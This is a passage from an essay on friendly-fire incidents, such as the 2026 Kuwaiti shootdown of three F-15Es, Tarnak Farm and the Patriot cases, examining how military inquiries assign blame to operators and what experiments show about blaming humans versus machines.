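The second case began with an official statement that blamed no individual. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) announced that Kuwaiti air defences had "mistakenly shot down" three F-15Es supporting the American campaign against Iran. The shootdown happened shortly after seven in the morning local time, during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

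Within a day, the Wall Street Journal had reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter was responsible, according to The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*. The phrase "air defences" had suggested a missile battery on the ground, and there were rumours of one. The Journal cited three people familiar with early reports, one of whom, a US official, said a single pilot had launched three missiles. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* relayed other sources who blamed "at least one" Kuwaiti fighter, which leaves open whether more than one was involved. Janes, the defence publisher, called the claim about one aircraft uncorroborated.

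The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) reported that Central Command declined to comment because its investigation was under way. Six months later, according to Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026), data from the Congressional Research Service, which does research for US lawmakers, listed all three jets as destroyed by friendly fire. The data establish the kind of loss but not who fired or why, so the case is poor evidence about causes. It is better evidence of how quickly one person can be blamed.

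If the Journal's sources were right, the pilot had more control than a Patriot crew. A fighter pilot launches each missile by choice and can often fly closer to look or hold fire, as the F-15 pilots could have done over Iraq in 1994. But to judge this pilot, we would need to know what was visible from the cockpit, whether the F-15Es answered an IFF query, and what ground controllers had said.

The Journal did report some of the wider circumstances. Its second source, as summarised in Ukrainska Pravda's *Kuwaiti pilot accidentally downs three US F-15s over Kuwait* (2026), said that Iranian drones had entered Kuwaiti airspace shortly before and that one had killed six US service members at a port. Kuwaiti officials were on edge when their radar detected approaching aircraft. The US Army later found that radar had not detected the drone that hit the port and that no alarm had sounded, but it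 assigned no blame and recommended no discipline, according to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026). The undetected attack may have made the defenders more willing to fire at the next aircraft, as the attack on the Stark may have done for the crew of the Vincennes, though nobody has shown that it did.

The headlines mostly omitted these circumstances. Ukrainska Pravda's headline named the pilot, and those in the trade press named the aircraft. There is no evidence that the officials who spoke to the Journal meant to divert attention from anyone else. But a story about one pilot's mistake leaves out how American and Kuwaiti commanders were sharing the airspace, and this one was circulating within a day, when the investigation had barely begun.

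## How military investigations arrive at individual fault

The table covers ten events from the preceding sections. It lists earlier causes only where an inquiry or official review identified them, and sanctions only where they became public.

| Event | Earlier causes found | People charged | Punishments | Sanctions on designers or senior command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Stark, 1987 | Mixed messages about the Iraqi threat | None, though investigators recommended two courts-martial | Two reprimands, which ended both careers | None known |
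| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Displays without altitude trend, IFF set that did not follow the track | None | None (a letter of censure was withdrawn) | None |
| Black Hawks, 1994 | Conflicting rules, incompatible radios, poor AWACS training | Six officers in the aircraft, of whom one stood trial and won acquittal | Reprimands, bans on flying or controlling | Task force commander removed, air commander criticised |
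| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Broad missile criteria, missing IFF codes, no data link | None | None | None known |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | Known misclassification left out of training | None | Reprimand proposed, apparently not issued | None known |
| USS Fitzgerald, 2017 | Fatigue, weak oversight by the Navy | Four officers | One conviction, two public censures | Head of the Seventh Fleet removed |
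| USS John S. McCain, 2017 | Touch-screen helm, missing procedures and training | Captain and a chief petty officer | Two convictions, loss of pay | As for the Fitzgerald |
| Flight PS752, 2020 | Weak command of the unit (Canadian finding) | Ten members of the armed forces | Prison terms of up to 13 years | None known |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Faulty IFF and data link, little joint training | None made public | Undisclosed; the captain left command in January 2025, on schedule according to the Navy | An admiral admitted fault, with no known penalty |
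| F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026 | None published | None reported | None reported | None reported |

No designer, contractor or procurement official is known to have faced a penalty over any of these events. Commanders above the crews lost posts or received formal criticism only after the 1994 shootdown and the 2017 collisions. Any punishment fell mostly on people close to the event.

However, operators often escaped punishment too, especially where software contributed most to the error. The Patriot crews, whose screens showed missiles that did not exist, are not known to have been punished. Criminal convictions followed only the two ship collisions and the PS752 shootdown, and software did not label a target in any of those cases. The table therefore gives little support to the idea that automation makes operators more likely to be punished. However, it covers only a small set of famous cases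 and has gaps because of official secrecy.

The Kuwait entry could still change. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026) relayed a report that Kuwaiti forces had declared the American jets hostile when they appeared on radar. If that is right, the pilot may have fired because someone else had identified the jets as hostile.

### Who investigates, and what they may ask

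One death can lead to several inquiries with different purposes. The two that most often support discipline in the US Army and Navy are internal. The Department of the Army's *Procedures for Administrative Investigations and Boards of Officers* (2016), usually called AR 15-6, governs the Army investigation. This version is more recent than the Patriot shootdowns. The Naval Justice School's *JAGMAN Investigations Handbook* (2024) explains the Navy investigation. The table compares these two with four other kinds.

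| Investigation | Who appoints it | Its task | Evidence it may use | Reach into design and procurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Army administrative investigation | A commander; for friendly fire, the combatant commander (who runs operations in the region) or a delegate | Answer the questions in the appointment memorandum | Anything a reasonable person would consider relevant | Possible if relevant, but contractors need not testify |
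| US Navy command investigation | Usually the commander of the unit involved | Establish what happened and address responsibility | Anything believable and authentic | Possible if the commander or investigator sees a need |
| US Air Force accident investigation board | A senior general, usually from the command that owns the aircraft | Give a public account and an opinion on the cause | Testimony and records, without confidential safety material | Covers equipment failure, but seldom the decision to buy |
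| US military safety investigation | A commander, through the safety organisation | Prevent a repeat | Also confidential statements, which commanders may not use for discipline | Yes, but the confidential part stays unpublished |
| UK service inquiry | For serious accidents, the Defence Safety Authority | Find causes and recommend changes, without apportioning blame | Witness statements that courts-martial generally cannot use against the witness | Yes |
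| Independent civil body, such as the NTSB | Acts on its own legal authority | Find the probable cause, without apportioning blame | Its own interviews, tests and subpoenas | Yes, but it seldom has a role in combat |

The NTSB could examine the 2017 collisions because each involved a civilian ship. It would normally have no role when a warship shoots down its own side's jet, so the most independent kind of inquiry was unavailable for most of the weapons cases.

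Independent bodies can hold manufacturers responsible. In 2011 a pilot in the Red Arrows, the Royal Air Force's display team, died after his ejection seat fired on the ground and its parachute failed to open. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, a civilian regulator, prosecuted the seat's maker, Martin-Baker, which pleaded guilty and was fined £1.1 million in 2018. The fault was mechanical, which made it easier to trace than a confusing display or a wrong label.

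Safety investigators promise confidentiality so that people will admit mistakes, and they can extend the promise to employees of the companies that built the equipment. Under AR 15-6, an Army investigator considering discipline can receive only the unprivileged part of this evidence. An engineer's frankest account of a design fault could therefore be in a report that nobody outside the safety system can read.

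### The commander's choice of investigator

Under Army rules against biased appointments, a commander should pass an investigation to the next superior if it will examine the commander's own policies or decisions. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the superior may have approved the same policies.

Other rules make it harder to follow the evidence up the chain of command. An investigator must normally outrank anyone whose conduct is in question. If the evidence points to someone more senior, the investigator must report this, and the appointing officer finds a higher-ranking replacement or a separate investigator for that part of the inquiry. Generally only five top officials, such as the Secretary of the Army and the Inspector General, can authorise an investigation into a general's alleged misconduct. These rules protect investigators from questioning their superiors,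 but they mean that each step up the hierarchy needs a new decision.

Rank also affects the right to reply. AR 15-6 requires investigators to offer majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels an interview before making an adverse finding against them, and to give them at least ten business days to respond to the finding. The Army has to give junior officers and enlisted soldiers, who staff most consoles, notice and a chance to respond only if it plans administrative action against them, so a critical finding can stand in a report without their reply.

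In the Navy, the commander who ordered the investigation can approve, modify, return or reject the report, according to Semper Admin Portal's *Command Investigations*. The handbook also allows the commander to ask another command to investigate, so an internal investigation is not necessarily biased. An admiral from a different strike group led the Gettysburg inquiry, for example.

The best evidence that the appointing body matters comes from three events that both the party running the operation and an outsider examined. US Central Command and the British board examined the Tornado shootdown, the US Navy and the NTSB the McCain collision, and Iran and Canada's forensic team the downing of PS752. In each case, the party that ran the operation put less weight on its own management than the outsider did.

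Three pairs of inquiries are not a controlled comparison, though, because the investigators had different tasks and evidence. The outside investigators also had their own interests. Canada, for example, was seeking redress from Iran. The British board also listed faults on its own side, including the Tornado's IFF failure, and the Navy's separate Comprehensive Review criticised the design of ship controls. The GAO's review of the Black Hawk inquiry found omissions that favoured the pilots, so internal investigators do not always lean against the operator.

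### Broken rules are easier to prove

The appointment memorandum defines the scope of an Army investigation, and investigators do not normally go beyond it without approval. They should still address wider matters if relevant, such as the policies, procedures, doctrine, training, resources and leadership listed in AR 15-6. The list does not include design or procurement. An investigator could raise these, but could not compel the contractor's engineers to explain their choices.

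The Navy expects investigators to address "responsibility and accountability" when they write their opinions. In the handbook's model opinion, which concerns a sailor who punched another, the investigator names the article of military law the sailor broke and matches each element of the offence to the facts. This method works well for an assault but badly for a helm whose designers had no specification to breach, or for a display that met its specification but did not show whether an aircraft was climbing.

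A finding in an Army investigation must be supported by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than not. A recording of someone ignoring an order easily meets that standard. To show that a poor display caused a death, an investigator would have to compare what happened with what the same crew would have done with a better display. Few commanders have the time or expertise for that comparison, and the Navy normally allows 30 days for a command investigation.

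In the American cases, prosecutors dropped or withdrew every homicide charge arising from the Black Hawk shootdown and the 2017 collisions, and the convictions after the collisions were for dereliction of duty. That charge requires a duty assigned to a particular person. A watch officer's duties are in the standing orders, but responsibility for a console's design may be spread over several offices and many years.

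Senior officers are easier to punish when they too have broken a specific rule. In 2004 American soldiers in Afghanistan killed one of their own, Corporal Patrick Tillman. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Results of Further Review of Reports* records a written reprimand and censure for Philip Kensinger, a retired lieutenant general and former commander of the Army's special operations forces. He had made false statements to investigators, failed to tell Tillman's family about the friendly-fire inquiry and failed to start a safety investigation on time. The Army did not censure him for the shooting or the conditions that led to it.

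A broken rule can still matter, because rules often exist to prevent the very error that occurred, as the Iranian rule against firing without an order did. But investigators go wrong when they treat the broken rule as a full explanation and do not ask why someone broke it or whether following it was practical.

### What classification hides

Classification probably affects the public account more than the investigators' own. Military investigators can obtain the clearances they need, but the public, the families and independent engineers cannot check their work.

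The Army's boards of inquiry into the 2003 Patriot shootdowns remain classified, and some of what outsiders know about them comes from phrases that Hawley quoted. The boards concentrated on the specifics of the incidents but also looked at training. The Army board judged Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to so low a standard. That finding extended beyond the operators, but the remedy was still to improve the crews. The Defense Science Board, which was outside the disciplinary process, recommended changing the system's operating philosophy as well. Its full report is also classified, but it published a summary.

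Secrecy can make an event look more like human error. The Navy's summary on the Gettysburg did this by leaving out the IFF fault. Secrecy can also protect operators, whose names and punishments the Navy withheld along with the technical material. Publishing a weakness in a missile defence system could help an enemy, and there is no evidence that anyone classified Patriot's or Aegis's faults in order to blame a crew.

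### Hindsight and outcome bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate the probability of four possible outcomes. People who did not know the result gave a British victory about a 34 per cent chance, while those told that the British had won gave it about 57 per cent. In a second experiment, he told people an outcome but asked them to answer as if they did not know it, and they still overestimated its probability.

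Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the same decision more harshly if it turns out badly, even when the result was partly a matter of luck. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which patients had suffered harm. Each case had two versions, which differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed from temporary to permanent.

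Those reviewers were experts judging their own field, so they are a better guide to military investigators than students would be. But they worked alone from written summaries, whereas a board hears witnesses, deliberates and takes legal advice. Nobody has shown that these steps remove the bias or measured how much remains.

The military also considers outcomes when deciding whether to investigate. Under AR 15-6, higher-ranking officers normally appoint the inquiry if an accident causes a death, a permanent total disability or at least $2 million in property damage. The Navy's definition of a "major incident" requires multiple deaths or substantial damage, along with signs of a significant departure from expected standards. This is a sensible use of limited staff, but near misses get less scrutiny as a result. Patriot soldiers nearly fired on an F/A-18 in Kuwait before the 2003 invasion,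 and the published accounts mention no inquiry into it. An inquiry then could have examined the false tracks before anyone died.

Neither bias explains why blame falls on operators in particular. Hindsight should make a designer who ignored a warning look just as foolish as a lieutenant who misread a screen. Operators are probably blamed more because their decision comes last and at an exact time, which makes it easy to imagine them deciding differently. An investigator who starts at the moment of firing and works backwards will reach the crew first, and may run out of time, authority or evidence before reaching the manufacturer.

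### Tarnak Farm: blame without automated targeting

If investigators blame operators just as readily when no machine has chosen the target, automation cannot be the only reason operators are blamed. The bombing at Tarnak Farm, a firing range near Kandahar, Afghanistan, provides a rough test of this.

On the night of 17 April 2002, Canadian soldiers were practising with live ammunition when two American F-16s passed over on their way home from a mission. *U.S. Pilots Blamed for Friendly Fire Incident* (Kozaryn, 2002) summarised the findings of the coalition's investigation. The pilots thought they were being attacked from the ground. Major Harry Schmidt, the wingman, asked an AWACS crew for permission to use his cannon, and they told him to stand by. They later asked for more information and told him to "hold fire". He gave them the information, declared self-defence and dropped a 500-pound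 laser-guided bomb, which killed four Canadians and wounded eight.

An American and a Canadian general led the investigation board, which found that the cause was the two pilots' failure to exercise flight discipline. The board found that failings in the pilots' immediate chain of command had contributed to the incident but not caused it. According to the Sun Journal, Schmidt said his superiors had never told him about the Canadian exercise. If so, a warning before take-off might well have saved the four soldiers, and it is hard to see why the omission was not also a cause. In the McCain case, by contrast, the NTSB put poor oversight first. Which failure investigators call "the cause" depends partly on what they want the finding to achieve.

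The American co-president of the board, Brigadier General Stephen Sargeant, then brought the charges himself, as Scoop's *Canadian Friendly Fire Incident Charges Preferred* reported. Schmidt and his flight lead, Major William Umbach, each faced four counts of involuntary manslaughter and eight of assault. Each could have gone to prison for up to 64 years, according to Fox News (2015). The Lawrence Journal-World (2003) called them the first Air Force pilots to face homicide charges over friendly fire in combat. But Lieutenant Colonel May had faced a negligent homicide charge over the 1994 shootdown of the Black Hawks in Iraq, so the claim is true only if that patrol does not count as combat.

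The investigator was a poor choice to bring the charges, because he had already committed himself to an account of the cause. But another officer, Colonel Patrick Rosenow, checked the case when he conducted the pre-trial hearing. He found enough evidence for a court-martial but recommended lesser measures, which he thought would serve good order and discipline (U.S. Air Force, *Friendly fire hearing officer recommends against courts-martial*, 2003).

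Lieutenant General Bruce Carlson, who made the final decision, largely agreed. He reprimanded Umbach for his leadership and recommended that the Air Force let him retire, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AF won't court-martial F-16 pilots*. Schmidt first demanded a court-martial, then a year later asked for the non-judicial hearing that Carlson had offered. The U.S. Air Force's *Pilot reprimanded, fined in friendly fire incident* (2004) reports that Carlson found Schmidt guilty of dereliction of duty, reprimanded him, took $5,672 of his pay and barred him from flying Air Force aircraft. The Air Force also published the reprimand, which accused Schmidt of "arrogance". He sued, and a federal judge ruled that the public interest outweighed his privacy, according to AVweb's *Friendly-Fire Pilot Loses Suit Against Air Force*.

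Schmidt fared much worse than the Patriot crews that shot down two friendly aircraft the following spring, which broadly matches how much control each had. A controller warned Schmidt in real time, and Umbach told him to make sure the target was not friendly. In Carlson's view, he could also have taken evasive action and waited at a safe distance. The Patriot crews had little time and were relying on a false label. The deaths of allied soldiers may have increased the pressure to punish Schmidt, but the Tornado's crew were also allies.

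Tarnak Farm therefore shows that investigators can blame the operator first even when there is no targeting software to protect, though this result is not inevitable. According to Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *Air Force drops homicide, assault charges in friendly fire deaths in Afghanistan*, Schmidt's lawyer, Charles Gittins, compared the case with 14 other friendly-fire accidents in Iraq and Afghanistan and argued that charges should never have been pursued. Gittins was defending a client, but if the other 14 led to no charges, as he implied, Tarnak Farm was the exception. The clearest difference between Schmidt and most of the operators in the table is that he ignored an explicit order, which was also the easiest thing to prove.

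### Individual answerability and just culture

Armed forces have good reasons to hold individuals answerable. They give young people control of lethal weapons, and an order to hold fire is useless if ignoring it has no consequences. Allied troops need to trust that aircrews overhead will obey orders. A finding of only systemic causes can also leave nobody answerable for a death, a concern that also supports holding ships' captains accountable.

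Advocates of "just culture", an approach that has spread through civil aviation and medicine, accept much of this. As European aviation law has defined it since 2014, just culture protects front-line staff from punishment for actions that match their experience and training, but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. The aim is to keep people reporting mistakes and faults, since fear of punishment leads them to hide what they know, as Iran's investigators also argued. Staff need to report faults like the failing IFF on the Gettysburg, although there is no evidence that fear of punishment was why nobody properly passed that one up the chain.

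In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the psychologist James Reason describes a substitution test for deciding whether to blame an individual. Investigators ask whether another person with the same training, in the same situation and with the same information, would probably have done the same. If so, punishing the individual achieves little. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado probably passes this test, since the British board found that they had followed their rules and training. Schmidt probably fails it, because Umbach saw the same flashes, urged caution and did not bomb.

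If a whole unit has slipped into a bad habit, everyone in it passes the test, and the habit continues unless somebody looks at who allowed it. In *Just Culture* (2007), the safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that who draws the line between honest mistakes and culpable acts matters more than where it lies. A commander who judges subordinates is also deciding how far his own conduct counts as a cause. Confidential safety investigations and UK service inquiries reduce this problem by separating learning from punishment, but somebody in the chain of command usually still decides on discipline.

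Militaries can also hold officers answerable without punishing them, by removing them from their posts. The US Navy said in 2022 that it had relieved an average of about 17 commanding officers a year between 2011 and 2021, according to IBTimes UK's *USS Michael Murphy Commander Quietly Relieved Mid-Deployment* (2026). Officers who manage weapons programmes or plan airspace could be removed in the same way, without proof that their decisions had caused a particular death.

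## Experiments on whom people blame when a human and a machine err together

Military investigators look at the operator first partly because of their rules, their deadlines and the evidence they can demand. Experiments remove these constraints by giving participants a short account of an accident whose facts are already settled and asking them to rate how much each party is to blame. If participants still over-blame the human, moral crumple zones begin in ordinary judgement, before any institution gets involved.

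Most of the experiments ask observers how blameworthy or responsible someone is. Some ask people who have just operated a system how responsible they feel, and a few look at punishment or payment. Elish's concept concerns what others do to the operator, so operators' own feelings are only indirect evidence for it.

### Two drivers in one car

In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry after neither the car nor the driver braked, and the driver died. A rumour spread that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators found no evidence of it. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked whether such reactions follow a general pattern. They described a car with a main driver and a second driver whose job was to correct the first. Each could be a human or a machine. In every version the car killed a pedestrian,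 and participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death.

In some versions only the second driver erred, by swerving off a safe course, and people mostly blamed that driver. When a machine overrode a careful human, blame ratings averaged 84 for the machine and 19 for the human. When a human overrode a correct machine, they averaged 87 for the human and 16 for the machine. People will thus blame a machine heavily when it alone is at fault.

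In other versions, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene, so both erred. The table gives the average ratings from the first study in the 2018 preprint *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, which surveyed 786 American online workers.

| Main driver | Second driver | Rating of main driver | Rating of second driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
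| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

The third row is the closest to air defence, since the machine errs first and the human fails to correct it. The human's blame rating is about 15 points higher than the machine's, but a human who failed to correct a machine got no more blame than one who failed to correct another human. The machine's rating was about ten points lower when a human supervised it than when a second machine did. In these ratings, an operator's presence protects the technology, as Elish argues, but the operator does not absorb the blame removed from the machine.

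The size of the gap is also in doubt. Across both kinds of shared car, people rated the human about 17 points above the machine in each of the first two studies. In a fourth study, which presented the crash in a realistic newspaper article, the gap was 11 points. The fifth used the same kind of article with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, and the gap fell to 2.6 points. This smaller gap is statistically reliable, and 33 of 40 demographic groups rated the human higher, but a rough calculation from the standard error puts it below a tenth of a standard deviation. The fifth study replicated the fourth, so the change of sample from online workers to the American public probably explains most of the drop. The effect seems to be about four times as strong among online workers.

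### Drivers who could not take over in time

A fair observer would blame an operator less for failing at something that had become very hard to do. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether people judge this way. They recruited 250 participants and later excluded 12. In their story, a car drives itself without trouble for a long time, then meets a situation it does not recognise and asks the driver to take over immediately. The driver fails, and the car crashes. Depending on the version, the driver had been paying attention, using the car's screen to look for a podcast or read the news, or daydreaming.

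Participants held the driver chiefly responsible, rating the vehicle about 65 points lower and the manufacturer about 56 points lower on a 100-point scale. They recognised that distracted drivers were less aware of the road and less able to take control, but their ratings of ability had no detectable effect on their ratings of responsibility. They blamed the daydreaming driver about as much as the one who had chosen to read the news. In their comments, many argued that the driver had agreed to supervise the car and should have known from the manual what that involved. Only a few mentioned that people are bad at supervising automation.

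This is the strongest experimental support for the crumple zone. However, although distraction makes a driver less able to respond, participants may have blamed drivers for being distracted in the first place. The Patriot crews of 2003 had done nothing comparable, so the attentive driver is a better match for them. Distraction added only about ten points to the driver's rating, which was far higher than the vehicle's or its maker's in every version. But the story does not explain why the attentive driver failed, and participants may have assumed carelessness. More than half of them had never driven a partially automated car.

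### When people blame the machine or its maker more

Other experiments contradict the crumple-zone prediction. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), about 160 people judged an AI system, a human and the system's developer. They blamed the developer most and gave the human (62) and the AI (59) similar ratings. The ratings depended strongly on which of two versions of the scenario people read, so the order is not a general ranking. Participants thought the outcome would have been far less likely without the AI than without the human, but they did not blame the AI more.

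Results for machines also vary. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reviews earlier research in which people blamed AI and human decision-makers similarly for bail decisions, and blamed autonomous systems more than systems that relied on human input. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation Franklin and colleagues tested.

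Several differences in experimental design help to explain the disagreement. One is whether the human can override the machine. Beckers and colleagues cite studies in which the car's occupant had no steering wheel, pedals or switch, and people shifted blame to the vehicle or its maker. That fits the contrast between the Therac-25 technicians and the pilots of Flight 447. Another difference is whether the human makes an identifiable mistake, as in all the car crashes where Awad and colleagues found a gap.

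Blame also depends on the kind of scenario. In moral dilemmas, where someone must choose whether to sacrifice one person to save several, people tend to blame humans more for harmful action and robots more for harmful inaction, according to the review in Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), *Robots in the moral loop*. In the car experiments, which involved accidents, both drivers failed to act, yet people blamed the machine less. The dilemma studies are a weaker guide to shootdowns than the car experiments, because their participants judge whether a choice was right, whereas most shootdowns were mistakes that nobody would defend as a choice.

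### A general, a pilot and a war crime

Few of these experiments have a military setting. Kneer and Christen (2024) used one in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, adapting a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Sparrow. In the scenario, a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but its pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. Half of the 307 participants, in the United States, Japan and Germany, read that the pilot was an experienced human, and the other half read that it was an AI system able to make its own decisions.

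People judged the bombing equally wrong in both versions but distributed the responsibility differently. They held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, by 0.6 standard deviations in the United States, 0.8 in Japan and 1.2 in Germany. They held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI, by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations in all three countries. The average responsibility assigned to the pilot and the general did not differ significantly between the versions. The greater responsibility assigned to the general contradicts a sentence in the paper's discussion, which says that people partly excuse commanders who work with autonomous systems.

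Here the blame moved up the chain of command, unlike after the downing of PS752. The comparison is imperfect because the story has no operator, so the general is the nearest person to the weapon. Under Elish's concept, we would also expect some blame to fall on the nearest human. A stricter test would add a junior officer with a few seconds to approve the strike. The pilot also committed a deliberate crime, whereas the crews in the shootdowns misidentified their targets.

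### What operators feel

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied the operator's own view by having 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash so that everyone experienced a failure.

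Participants with a single option felt much less responsible than the others. Group membership accounted for about a third of the variation in the ranked answers, as calculated from the published test statistic. The single-option group also felt they had known less and contributed less to the crash. People with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between groups, and ratings of the system's differed only slightly, so the single-option group did not clearly shift responsibility to anyone else.

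A person who can only accept or reject one recommendation is in much the same position as a human in the loop on an air defence system. Participants in that group rejected the recommendation in 22 of 700 decisions. The recommendations were also right every time until the last emergency, so participants had little reason to reject them. The experiment did not ask outsiders to judge these operators, but the driving study suggests that outsiders would make little allowance for them. If so, operators' and outsiders' views would differ most where the operator has the least choice.

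Obeying people has a similar effect. In *Only giving orders?*, participants either chose freely whether to harm another person or followed orders. Researchers estimated their sense of agency, the feeling of having caused something, from how long the gap between action and outcome seemed, because it seems shorter to people who feel in control. Orders weakened this feeling, whatever the status of the person giving them. No machine was involved, so it is only a conjecture that a recommendation on a console has the same effect as an officer's order.

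### Who pays

There is less evidence on punishment than on blame, and the findings do not fully match. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, first described a laboratory experiment on people who delegate a task that then harms others. According to Kneer and Christen's summary of the published version, superiors escaped punishment more easily when they delegated to a machine than when they delegated to a human.

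Kneer and Christen consider this consistent with their finding that a general who sends an AI is less responsible than a human pilot who commits the crime himself. Their like-for-like comparison suggests the opposite, since participants held the general more responsible when the pilot was an AI than when the pilot was human. Both results could be right, because observers can hold someone responsible without wanting to punish them. Senior officers in the military cases were sometimes treated this way, such as the admiral who admitted fault over the Gettysburg and faced no known penalty.

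Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Lima and colleagues in which people assigned responsibility for machine-caused harm to both developers and users but expected developers to pay more. They also cite a study in which real jurors held companies to a higher standard than individuals. So where a manufacturer can be a defendant, the operator may not bear most of the cost.

### When the machine cannot be a defendant

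Nguyen and colleagues came closest to a legal setting. They taught 199 Americans the basic tests for negligence and gave each two invented cases, such as a fake kidnapping using a cloned voice. The participants assigned percentages of fault to the victim, the company that had deployed the AI, the person who had used it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

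In the first round, 36 per cent of the participants gave the AI some of the fault. The second round removed the AI from the list of those they could blame, and its share often went to the user or the victim rather than the company. This happened in 27 to 73 per cent of the cases where someone had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it. The range is too wide to say how common the shift is, but the experiment shows how a crumple zone could form without any prejudice against operators, because people can no longer blame the machine.

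A court-martial tries members of the armed forces, which leaves out the manufacturer as well as the machine. If blame shifts there as it did in this experiment, the accused would bear more of it than the users did, since the users still shared the fault with a company. None of these studies tested this on a military panel.

### From online ratings to boards and courts-martial

Participants in these studies knew that the cases were invented. Awad and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but argue that it distorts people's predictions of their own behaviour more than their judgements of others. That is reasonable, and the large samples are a strength. But Beckers, Nguyen, Faas, and Kneer and Christen, with their colleagues, all recruited online workers, and Awad and colleagues found a much larger gap in blame in samples of that kind than among the general public.

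Participants reading an invented case also learn at the start that the machine failed. After a real shootdown, the public may not learn this for months, if ever, so people may at first blame operators more than the experiments suggest. A board of inquiry shares the participants' hindsight but spends weeks on the evidence, so a rating given after reading one paragraph is a poor guide to what a board would find.

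Courts-martial also differ because a commander has already chosen whom to charge. That choice decided most of the American cases, and none of the experiments covers it.

Soldiers may also judge and behave differently from civilians. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* repeated obedience research with military participants because civilian volunteers may be used to more autonomy. Tossell and colleagues worked with 62 American cadets, who spent three months with either a robot or a human adviser and then faced a wartime dilemma. About 49 per cent of those with the robot and 48 per cent of those with the human changed their answer after receiving advice. The study shows that cadets take advice from machines, but it did not measure blame, so it does not show how they would judge a comrade who had taken bad advice.

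Professional knowledge does not guarantee fairer judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares reliance on AI at the US Military Academy and among the general public, warns that the average officer may not understand the technology's risks. It also repeats an account of the Vincennes shootdown in which Aegis correctly identified Iran Air 655 as an airliner and the crew rejected the identification. By omitting the misleading IFF reading, this account makes the operators look more at fault than they were.

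## When it is fair to blame an operator with seconds to act

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), most philosophers consider control and knowledge each necessary for blame and together sufficient. A person who lacked either therefore has an excuse, unless the lack was their own fault.

### The control condition

Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, excused people who act under compulsion or through ignorance. He counted an act as compelled only if its cause lay outside the person, as when a wind carries someone away. He thought sailors who throw their cargo overboard in a storm still choose to do it. By this standard, an operator who approves a launch almost always acts voluntarily. But Aristotle also allowed pardon for people who do wrong under pressure that "overstrains human nature", which could cover a crew expecting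 to die within seconds.

Many modern philosophers define control as the power to do otherwise. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that people can be responsible without that power. For example, a learner driver steers right in a car with dual controls. If she had tried to turn left, her instructor would have forced the car right. She could not have made the car go left, but she steered it herself and is responsible for the turn. Fischer and Ravizza call the control she had guidance control. *An Analysis of Fischer and Ravizza's View of Moderate Reasons-Responsiveness* explains that, for guidance control, the process behind the action must be the person's own. The process must also respond to reasons, so that the person would have acted differently in at least some situations that called for it.

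Air defence crews meet the second requirement only in part. A crew would presumably hold fire if the screen showed a friendly IFF reply, so its decisions respond to some reasons. But a crew that fires whenever a missile symbol appears will notice a reason to hold fire only if the software displays one. Such a crew controls whether it launches a missile but has little control over whether the target is an enemy.

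### The knowledge condition

For Aristotle, ignorance excuses people when it concerns the circumstances of the act, such as whom they are acting on. His examples include Merope, a queen in Greek legend who mistook her own son for an enemy, and a man who let off a catapult when he only wanted to show how it worked. Merope's mistake is much like friendly fire. The man with the catapult resembles the tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown, who by Hawley's account set off a launch while meaning only to prepare for one.

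Ignorance does not excuse someone who ought to have found out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, who presses a wall button at a fitness centre and starts the treadmill Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems blameless, unless he had failed to read a warning sign above it.

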